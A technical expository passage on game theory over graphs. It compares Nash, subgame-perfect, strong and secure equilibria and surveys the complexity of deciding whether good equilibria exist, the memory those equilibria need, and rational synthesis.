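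For win/lose objectives, the payoff can jump in the limit, so this proof fails. *Constrained Existence Problem for Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria with ω-Regular Boolean Objectives* (Brihaye, Goeminne and colleagues, 2018) gives a Büchi example in which Player 1 wants to visit v₁ infinitely often but plans to leave for good whenever the token reaches v₂. Changing finitely many of these decisions only delays the departure. Player 1 gains only by changing infinitely many, and no finite part of the tree shows this gain.

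Subgame-perfect equilibria nevertheless exist for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, and Brice and colleagues credit Ummels (2006) with the proof.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium can fail to exist in *mean-payoff games*, where each edge gives every player a reward and each player wants a high long-run average reward per step. These games always have a Nash equilibrium, but Brice and colleagues recall a two-player game on four vertices with no subgame-perfect equilibrium. To see how this can happen, suppose Player 1 can move from a to b or c, and Player 2 can move from b to a or d. Once the token reaches c or d, it stays there.

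| Play | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| moves between a and b forever | 2 | 0 |
| ends at c | 1 | 2 |
| ends at d | 0 | 1 |

Suppose this game had a subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomisation. Then, after every history, the token must eventually stop moving between a and b, because otherwise Player 2 would get 0 and could get 1 by moving to d.

Player 2 must therefore plan to move to d at infinitely many of the possible visits to b. If Player 2 stopped doing so at some point, Player 1 could get 2 by also staying in the cycle from then on, and the token would never leave it.

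Now take two consecutive visits at which Player 2 plans to move to d. Just before the second, Player 1 is at a and would get 0 by continuing, so Player 1 moves to c there, if not earlier. At the first of these visits, Player 2 would therefore get 2 by going back to a but only 1 by moving to d. Player 2 gains by changing the plan, a contradiction.

Each of these deviations gains at least 1, so ignoring smaller gains would not rule any of them out. The game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which Player 1 moves to c at once because Player 2 threatens to move to d.

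### Two players who can only help each other

Even where subgame-perfect equilibria exist, they may be as bad as possible. In the following reachability game, the token starts at a.

| Vertex | Owner | Edges | Target of |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Player 1 | to b, to x | nobody |
| x | Player 1 | to a | Player 2 |
| b | Player 2 | to a, to y | nobody |
| y | Player 2 | to b | Player 1 |

Player 1 can detour from a through Player 2's target x, and Player 2 can detour from b through Player 1's target y. Both players win if each detours once, as in the play that starts a, x, a, b, y.

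Suppose both players always refuse the detour. Then the token moves between a and b forever, and nobody wins. If Player 1 deviates, the token may visit x, but it never visits y, because only Player 2 can take it there. Deviating therefore doesn't change Player 1's result, and the same argument applies to Player 2. This holds after every history, so the profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

No player makes an empty threat here. A player does equally well by refusing or by helping, so subgame perfection allows both. It is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium for each player to make the detour if the other has not won yet, and then both win. We already knew that some subgame-perfect equilibrium visits both targets, because the arena is strongly connected, but this does not exclude the one that visits neither.

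The problem is not specific to reachability:

- *Fewest steps and Büchi.* The same strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both costs are infinite, or in which both players lose, because neither player can affect their own result.
- *Safety and co-Büchi.* Suppose each player chooses between a direct edge to the other player's vertex and a route through a vertex that the other wants to avoid. If both always choose the harmful route, both lose, and neither can change their own result.

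The equilibrium in which Player 1 waits forever in the game with vertices v₀ to v₄ is also subgame-perfect, because Player 2 is indifferent once play reaches v₁.

### Deviating together

In the signing game and the detour game, the players could escape the poor outcome by changing their strategies together. A *strong equilibrium* is a profile from which no coalition gains by deviating jointly while the other players keep their strategies. A coalition is any group of one or more players, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

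Brice notes that authors disagree about when a coalition gains. Two definitions are useful to compare:

- *Everybody gains:* every member gets a strictly better result.
- *Somebody gains and nobody loses:* at least one member gets a better result, and no member gets a worse one.

Both definitions exclude the poor equilibria of the two games. If both players refuse to sign, or both refuse the detour, they can agree to change their choice together, and both gain. The equilibria in which both players win are strong, because no coalition can improve on them.

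Only the second definition implies Pareto optimality. The coalition of all players can produce any play from the starting vertex, so if some play were better for one player and worse for none, the coalition would gain under the second definition by switching to it. Under the first definition, the coalition gains only if the new play is better for every player.

The game with vertices v₀ to v₄ shows how the two definitions differ. In its best equilibrium, the players' costs are 6 and 3, but together they could go straight to v₄ at a cost of 3 each. Player 1 would gain and Player 2 would lose nothing, so the equilibrium fails the second definition. It satisfies the first, because Player 2 cannot arrive in fewer than 3 steps and so never gains by joining a coalition. For the same reason, the equilibrium in which Player 1 never arrives also satisfies the first definition.

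Brice mentions a third version, in which a coalition gains if any member does, even if other members lose. The coalition of all players could then object to any outcome that doesn't give every player their best possible result. If the players' targets are incompatible, no outcome does.

Even under the first definition, a strong equilibrium may not exist. In the shortest-path game with final vertices x, y and z, every Nash equilibrium ends at z, with costs of 6 and 4. The two players could reduce their costs to 3 each by moving to y together, so no equilibrium is strong. Once they agreed on y, Player 1 would still prefer to move to x. The joint move to y counts anyway, because the definition does not require a coalition's deviation to be stable.

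### Harming nobody without a loss

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Marcin Jurdziński introduced *secure equilibria* for two-player games. A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player can harm the other without also getting a worse result themselves. We can think of each player as caring first about their own result and, if that stays the same, preferring that the other does badly.

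In the usual definition of secure equilibrium for more than two players, a deviation that leaves the deviator's own payoff unchanged is forbidden only if it harms at least one other player and helps none. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (De Pril, Flesch and colleagues, 2014) shows why the last condition is needed, using a game in which only Player 1 has a choice. One option gives Players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 1, 2 and 0, and the other gives them 1, 0 and 2. Whichever Player 1 chooses, switching would harm somebody without changing Player 1's payoff, so the game would have no equilibrium if the definition forbade all such harm.

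With this definition, De Pril and colleagues prove that secure equilibria exist for any number of players with win/lose objectives, and also when players want to reach their targets in as few steps as possible. For win/lose objectives, they change the payoffs so that a Nash equilibrium of the new game is a secure equilibrium of the original. With n players, we can give each player n points for winning and subtract one point for every other player who wins. Going from losing to winning gains at least one point, since at most n − 1 others can win. A player whose own result stays the same gains points only if fewer others win. In a Nash equilibrium of the new game, no player can make either kind of gain.

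Security does not remove the poor outcomes in our two games. If both players refuse to sign, both already lose, so nobody can harm them further and the equilibrium is secure. The same is true if both refuse the detour, and in that game security even rules out every better outcome:

- *Only one player wins.* The loser made the detour for the winner, and could refuse it without doing any worse.
- *Both win.* Whoever wins first could refuse to make the detour for the other, since nothing can take their own win away.

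So nobody wins in any secure equilibrium of the detour game. Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues define the *subgame-perfect secure equilibrium*, which must be secure after every history, and prove that one always exists for two players who want to arrive quickly. Refusing every detour also satisfies this definition.

The result changes if the players have Büchi objectives, which require them to visit their targets infinitely often. Suppose each player makes one detour every time the token arrives, and both refuse forever once either has skipped one. A player who withholds help then loses as well, so this equilibrium is secure and both players win. Mizuno, Takata and Seki (2025) turn this reasoning into a general condition in *Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*. The play must have the desired winners, and at every vertex along it, the other players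 must be able to retaliate against anyone who tries to gain or to do harm.

Brice applies the same idea to exchanges between agents who do not trust each other. Three agents trade an endless supply of items, and each acts as an intermediary for the other two. An agent who helps to cheat another loses all later trade with the victim. The thesis calls a profile a *strong secure equilibrium* if no coalition can harm an outsider without harming one of its own members. This condition alone does not guarantee a good outcome, since players who already lose cannot be harmed. Brice therefore also requires the protocol to give the desired result.

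### Existence or quality

The table compares the definitions for win/lose objectives and for players who want to arrive in as few steps as possible.

| Definition | Both refuse to sign | Both refuse the detour | Always exists | Always Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | allowed | allowed | yes | no |
| Subgame-perfect | excluded | allowed | yes | no |
| Secure | allowed | allowed | yes | no |
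| Strong, everybody gains | excluded | excluded | no | no |
| Strong, somebody gains and nobody loses | excluded | excluded | no | yes |

No definition satisfied only by Nash equilibria could have "yes" in both of the last two columns. Brihaye and colleagues showed that the game with vertices v₀ to v₄ has no Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. If every game has an equilibrium that satisfies the definition, the one in this game must therefore have a poor outcome.

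Every two-player game with win/lose objectives has a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is strong under both definitions, because the only coalitions are the two single players and the pair. With three players, a win/lose game may have no Pareto-optimal equilibrium.

When costs are whole numbers, some equilibrium always meets the weaker requirement that no other equilibrium is better. This requirement excludes the poor equilibria of the signing game and the detour game, but not the costs of 6 and 3 in the game with vertices v₀ to v₄.

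## Deciding whether a good equilibrium exists

No definition of equilibrium guarantees both that an equilibrium exists and that its outcome is good, so we have to examine each game separately. A Nash equilibrium always exists, but everybody may lose in the one we compute. In 2008, Ummels therefore asked whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that meets given requirements, where each player may be required to win, required to lose or left unconstrained. This is the *constrained existence problem*. In a shortest-path game, each player has an upper bound on their cost instead, and a bound of +∞ accepts any cost.

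In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the value, so an equilibrium in which Player 1 wins exists exactly when Player 1 can force a win. With other goals, the answer depends on the combination of requirements. In the game with vertices v₀ to v₄, no equilibrium has both costs at most 3, but one has costs of at most 6 and 3.

### Guessing a path and checking it

Brihaye and colleagues turn the condition for equilibrium outcomes into an algorithm for games in which players count steps:

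1. Guess a path followed by a cycle that the token repeats forever.
2. Check that each player's cost on this play is within their bound.
3. Check that each player's remaining cost is at most their value at each of their own vertices before they arrive.

For the bounds 6 and 3, a correct guess is the play that goes from v₀ to v₁ and then repeats the cycle v₀, v₂, v₃. We already know that this play is an equilibrium outcome with costs 6 and 3, so the answer is yes.

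A real computer cannot guess, so in practice it tries many candidates in the first step. The other two steps take *polynomial time*, meaning the number of operations is at most some fixed power of the size of the game. A problem belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is the path, provided that a short enough path always exists.

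To shorten a path, we cut out every cycle on which no player arrives for the first time. As on strongly connected arenas, the shorter path is still an equilibrium outcome, no player's cost increases, and each new arrival comes at most |V| steps after the previous one.

After the last arrival, the token closes a cycle within |V| steps and then repeats it forever. With n players, the path and the cycle together have at most (n + 1) · |V| steps.

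This limit could not be much lower. Suppose a corridor of 90 vertices ends at a junction with ten targets, one for each of ten players. Each target leads back to the start of the corridor. An eleventh player, who has already arrived, owns all 100 vertices. The token must go through the corridor ten times to reach every target, so the last player arrives after 909 steps. The limit for the whole path is 12 · 100 = 1,200.

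Removing cycles is safe only because the bounds are upper bounds. In the three-vertex game, an equilibrium play with a cost of exactly 1,000 has to wait at vertex a, and removing the wait lowers the cost to 2.

For Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, who wins depends only on which vertices the token visits infinitely often. Ummels's algorithm guesses this set. The token must be able to move from any vertex of the set to any other without leaving it, so that it can visit all of them infinitely often. The algorithm then checks who wins such a play, and whether the whole play, including the path to the set, avoids the winning region of every player who loses.

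### Why the path is hard to find

The number of candidate paths can grow exponentially with the size of the arena. Bhaduri shows, by a translation from the *satisfiability problem* (SAT), that we probably cannot avoid this difficulty. In SAT, we have a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false", and have to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes all of them hold. SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and nobody knows such an algorithm.

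This example has three variables, x, y and z, and the following three conditions. Each condition becomes a player, whose targets are the settings that make the condition hold.

| Player | Condition | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is true or y is true | "x true", "y true" |
| 2 | x is false or z is true | "x false", "z true" |
| 3 | y is false or z is false | "y false", "z false" |

Player 0 owns every vertex and has already won at the start. Player 0 moves the token to "x true" or "x false", then to "y true" or "y false", and then to "z true" or "z false", where it stays. Every play is an equilibrium outcome, because Player 0 cannot gain by deviating and no other player makes any decisions.

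All four players win exactly when the chosen settings make all three conditions hold. This happens in two of the eight plays, one with x and z true and y false, the other with the opposite settings. With 50 variables, the arena has only 101 vertices but more than 10¹⁵ plays. An efficient algorithm for the constrained existence problem would determine whether all players win in at least one of these plays, and would therefore solve SAT efficiently.

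A central planner who controlled every player would have just as much trouble finding a play in which everybody wins, so the difficulty does not come from the players' incentives. The same argument applies to shortest paths if we require every player to reach a target within as many steps as there are variables.

For safety and co-Büchi objectives, Bhaduri gives each of the six settings its own player, who wants to avoid all vertices with that setting. After choosing the settings, Player 0 must also visit, for each condition, a vertex with a setting that makes that condition hold. The token then returns to the start. Every play visits at least three of the six settings, so at least three of these players lose. Exactly three lose if and only if the chosen settings make every condition hold. Deciding whether some equilibrium has at least a given number of winners is therefore NP-complete.

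Ummels shows that the problem is hard for co-Büchi games even if we require only one particular player to win. This proof does use the players' incentives. The token goes round the list of conditions forever, and at each condition Player 0 chooses a setting that makes it hold. The vertices for the settings of x belong to a Player x, who wants to see "x true" only finitely often. From "x true", the token must continue to the next condition, but from "x false", Player x can also send it to a dead end, which Player 0 wants to avoid.

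If some assignment of true or false to the variables makes all the conditions hold, Player 0 can use it in every round. Player x then wins whenever x is false, and may lose when x is true but never gets to make a decision in that case. Nobody can gain by deviating, so there is an equilibrium in which Player 0 wins.

Now suppose that no choice of settings makes all the conditions hold. If the token never goes to the dead end, some variable x must appear infinitely often with both settings, since otherwise the settings that keep appearing would make every condition hold. Player x then loses, but could win by sending the token from "x false" to the dead end. Player 0 therefore doesn't win in any equilibrium.

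### Büchi games and games with few players

These proofs need a separate player for each condition, variable or setting. If the number of players is fixed, Ummels solves Büchi and co-Büchi games in polynomial time by trying every possible set of winners. Three players have at most eight such sets. For each set, the algorithm deletes the vertices from which a loser could force a win, then looks for a suitable set of vertices that the token can cycle through forever.

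With Büchi objectives, the problem takes polynomial time however many players there are. Visiting more vertices infinitely often never makes a winning player lose, so it is enough to consider plays that visit as many vertices as possible infinitely often. With co-Büchi objectives, each additional vertex visited infinitely often may make a player lose, and the choice of which vertices to leave out can encode SAT.

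Ummels's algorithm first calculates every player's winning region and deletes the targets of all players whom we require to lose. It then splits the remaining arena into its strongly connected components, the largest sets in which the token can move from any vertex to any other, and treats each one as follows:

- If the component contains no target of some player whom we require to win, the algorithm discards it.
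- Otherwise, it deletes the winning region of every player who has no target in the component.
- If this deletes nothing, a tour of the component is an equilibrium outcome, provided that the token can get there without entering those regions.
- If it deletes something, the algorithm splits what is left into components again and repeats the procedure.

Each repetition works on a smaller set, so the algorithm handles at most |V| sets in total. The following game shows how it proceeds.

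| Vertex | Owner | Edges | Target of |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Player 1 | to b | Player 1 |
| b | Player 2 | to a, to c | nobody |
| c | Player 3 | to a, to d | Player 2 |
| d | Player 3 | to d | Player 3 |

Player 3 can force a win from c and d, and no other player can force a win from any vertex. Suppose we require Player 1 to win. The component {a, b, c} contains no target of Player 3, so the algorithm deletes c. In the remaining component {a, b}, Players 2 and 3 lose, but neither can force a win from a or b, so the algorithm deletes nothing more. Moving between a and b forever is an equilibrium outcome. If Player 2 moved to c, Player 3 would go on to d.

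If we require both Player 1 and Player 2 to win, the algorithm discards {a, b} because it contains no target of Player 2, and finds no such equilibrium. The two could win together by touring a, b and c, but Player 3 would leave the tour at c.

### Asking for the best outcome

Instead of setting a requirement for each player, we can ask for a minimum social welfare, for example that at least five players reach their targets with a total cost of at most 40. Brihaye and colleagues show that this version is also NP-complete when each player's cost is the number of steps.

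Deciding whether a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists seems harder. After guessing a path, we have to check that no other play is better for some player and worse for none. Such a play would quickly prove that our path is not Pareto optimal, but no equally short proof that none exists is known. Brihaye and colleagues show that the problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and that an algorithm could solve it by guessing a path and then consulting a solver for NP problems. They leave open where between these limits its difficulty lies.

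Bhaduri's lower bound and algorithm for the Pareto version in concurrent games both have gaps. The lower bound reuses the game in which Player 0 owns every vertex. Every play of that game is an equilibrium outcome, including the Pareto-optimal ones, so the answer is yes whether or not the conditions can hold together. The algorithm looks for an equilibrium with as many winners as any play has. In the game where Player 1 chooses between their own target and the target of nine other players, the only equilibrium outcome has one winner and is Pareto optimal, but the algorithm rejects it because another play has nine winners.

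For turn-based Büchi games, we can use Ummels's algorithm to solve the Pareto version in polynomial time. If we run it without requirements on who wins, it produces at most |V| components, and the winners of any equilibrium all win on a tour of one of them. We then check whether another tour of the arena keeps all the winners of one of these tours and adds at least one more.

If each player's cost is the number of steps they take to reach their target, we can also calculate the price of stability and the price of anarchy with a series of yes-or-no questions. If all players reach their targets in some equilibrium, they also do so in one with a total cost of at most n² · |V|, where n is the number of players and |V| the number of vertices. With ten players and 100 vertices, this bound is 10,000, so a binary search finds the lowest total cost of an equilibrium in 14 questions. A similar search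 finds the lowest total cost of any play.

The price of anarchy depends on the highest total cost of an equilibrium, so we can't just cut out cycles, which would lower the cost. But suppose an equilibrium outcome takes more than 2 · |V| steps from one arrival to the next. The token then repeats a vertex within the first |V| steps, when every player who has yet to arrive still has more than |V| steps to go. No finite value is that large, so the value must be +∞ at every vertex these players own on the path so far. Repeating the cycle forever therefore also gives an equilibrium outcome. So either some player never arrives in some equilibrium, which makes the price of anarchy infinite, or every player arrives within 2n · |V| steps in every equilibrium. In both cases, we can check a guessed path in polynomial time.

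### Subgame-perfect equilibria are harder

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the outcomes a player will accept at a vertex depend on who has already arrived. A player who has arrived loses nothing by carrying out a threat, but a player still on the way will not carry out a threat that delays them. Brihaye and colleagues therefore record the set of players who have arrived along with the current vertex. This can multiply the number of vertices by 2ⁿ.

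The paths we need to guess still have at most (n + 1) · |V| steps, so the extra difficulty comes from calculating what the players will accept. For reachability objectives and for players who count steps, the versions with individual requirements, social welfare and Pareto optimality are *PSPACE-complete*. An algorithm can solve such problems with polynomial memory but may need exponential time. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it also contains harder problems.

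With co-Büchi objectives, no player's result is ever settled, so the algorithm has no such set to record. Brice shows that the constrained existence problem for subgame-perfect equilibria in these games is only NP-complete.

### How much memory a good equilibrium needs

Players may need more memory in a good equilibrium than in an arbitrary one. Main shows this with a four-player reachability game in which each Player i wants to reach a target tᵢ.

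| Vertex | Owner | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Player 1 | to v₁, to t₂ |
| v₁ | Player 3 | to v₀, to v₂, to v₃ |
| v₂ | Player 4 | to v₁, to t₁, to v₃ |
| v₃ | Player 1 | to t₃, to t₄ |

From t₁, the token returns to v₂, and the other targets are final. Players 1 and 2 can both win if the token goes from v₀ through v₁ and v₂ to t₁, returns the same way to v₀ and then goes to t₂. Player 1 needs memory for two reasons:

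- Player 1 has to move to v₁ on the first visit to v₀ and to t₂ on the second.
- Players 3 and 4 lose on this path, and either of them could move to v₃ instead. Player 1 then has to send the token to the other one's target. If Player 1 always chose t₃, Player 3 would gain by moving to v₃, and if Player 1 always chose t₄, Player 4 would.

For this path, the standard punishment construction takes 13 memory states. Main's construction needs only four, one for each combination of the next target and the losing player who moved last.

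Main's memory bounds for reachability, safety and shortest-path games also apply to good equilibria, because from any Nash equilibrium we can construct another that stays within the bounds and is at least as good for every player. In a reachability game, the number of memory states is at most the number of losing players times the number of separate arrivals at targets, counting each factor as at least 1. With ten players, this is at most 25, regardless of the arena's size.

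| Goal | Can some equilibrium meet given requirements? | Memory states per player that suffice to match or improve any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NP-complete | n² |
| Safety | NP-complete | n² + 2n |
| Shortest path | NP-complete | n² + 2n |
| Büchi | polynomial time | \|V\| + n² + n |
| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | \|V\| + 2n |

The bound for shortest paths assumes that all players have the same edge weights. The bounds in the last two rows depend on the arena, and Main's example shows why they must. The token moves along p stations towards a final vertex where Player 2 wins. At each station, Player 2 can continue or end the game, in which case both players lose. After each station, Player 1 can move on to the next one or return to any earlier one, and Player 1 wins if the token travels forever. To prevent this, Player 2 must end the game as soon as Player 1 turns back. Player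 2 must therefore recognise a station that the token has already visited, which takes at least p memory states.

In a reachability game, a losing player's target is not on the agreed path. The player therefore gains nothing by going back and forth along that path, so the others do not need to remember such a deviation.

### Other kinds of games

In concurrent games, an equilibrium without randomisation may not exist. Still, Bhaduri finds that deciding whether there is one with at least a given number of winners is no harder than in turn-based games. The problem is NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives and takes polynomial time for Büchi objectives.

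The problem is much harder when the token moves at random from some vertices and each player wants a high expected payoff. Asadi and colleagues recall that no algorithm can decide, for every such game, whether some equilibrium gives a player a payoff within a given range. This is true even with ten players, and also if the players may not randomise.

If the players must use stationary strategies, the problem becomes decidable, and it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Asadi and colleagues make it easier by accepting ε-equilibria. Their algorithm must answer yes if an exact equilibrium meets the requirements, and no if no ε-equilibrium meets them to within ε. In all other cases, it may give either answer.

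The algorithm guesses the probabilities as floating-point numbers and then checks, for each player, whether switching strategies would gain that player more than ε. Each check takes one call to a solver for NP problems. This approximate version is still NP-hard.

Brice studies goals that involve running totals. In energy games, where a player must keep a supply from running out, the constrained existence problem is undecidable. A program that tries one candidate after another will eventually confirm every "yes", but no program can confirm every "no". In discounted-sum games, where later weights count for less, a program can confirm every "no". An algorithm that always answers correctly for these games would also solve the *target discounted-sum problem*, which was a long-standing open question when Brice wrote. The problem is to decide whether some endless sequence of two given numbers has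 a given discounted sum.

Players may also have preferences that do not fit any single goal. For example, a player may want to visit one set infinitely often and, among plays that do equally well on this, prefer those that reach another set quickly. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026), in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, describe each player's preferences by a finite automaton that reads two plays side by side and accepts if the player prefers the second. The preferences may be cyclic or leave some plays incomparable. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists in these games is PSPACE-complete, and adding requirements does not make it harder. The best earlier algorithm took doubly exponential time.

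### One good equilibrium or only good ones

The constrained existence problem asks for one good equilibrium. This is enough if the same designer programs every component, or if the players will follow an equilibrium that somebody suggests to them. Often, though, the designer controls only one player, the system, and the others choose their own strategies. *Rational synthesis* is the search for a strategy of the system that achieves some property when the others respond with an equilibrium among themselves. It has two versions:

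- In *cooperative* rational synthesis, the property has to hold in at least one equilibrium of the others.
- In *non-cooperative* rational synthesis, it has to hold in all of them.

Cooperative and non-cooperative synthesis can have different answers in the signing game. If the system is one of two signatories and always signs, the other one also signs in every equilibrium, so both versions have a solution. With ten signatories, if the system goes first and signs, the other nine have 503 equilibria in positional strategies. In 502 of them, at least two players refuse, so the document remains unsigned. Cooperative synthesis therefore has a solution, but non-cooperative synthesis does not. If we assume the nine respond with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, they all sign, so non-cooperative synthesis also has a solution.

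*Rational verification* checks whether a property holds in every equilibrium of the other players when the system's strategy is given. We can treat this as a constrained existence problem. If the strategy is positional, we delete the edges that the system does not choose, and the strategy passes if the remaining game has no equilibrium in which the property fails. If the property is that the system wins and all players have Büchi objectives, Ummels's algorithm decides this in polynomial time. If the strategy uses m memory states, we first make m copies of the arena.

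Bruyère and colleagues show that cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete for preferences given by automata. So is verification, whether the property has to hold in one equilibrium or in all. Non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable. We can therefore test any proposed finite-memory strategy, but in the non-cooperative case no algorithm can always tell whether a suitable one exists. Non-cooperative synthesis is decidable, however, for ordinary win/lose objectives.

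A requirement on all equilibria is also trivially met if there are none. As we saw, some mean-payoff games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. A system strategy that leaves the other players in such a game would meet the requirement however bad the outcomes were. Brice therefore proposes to test the strategy against all responses that are as rational as possible, meaning ε-equilibria after every history with ε as small as the game allows. In mean-payoff games, a polynomial-time algorithm that can repeatedly call a solver for NP problems can decide this.
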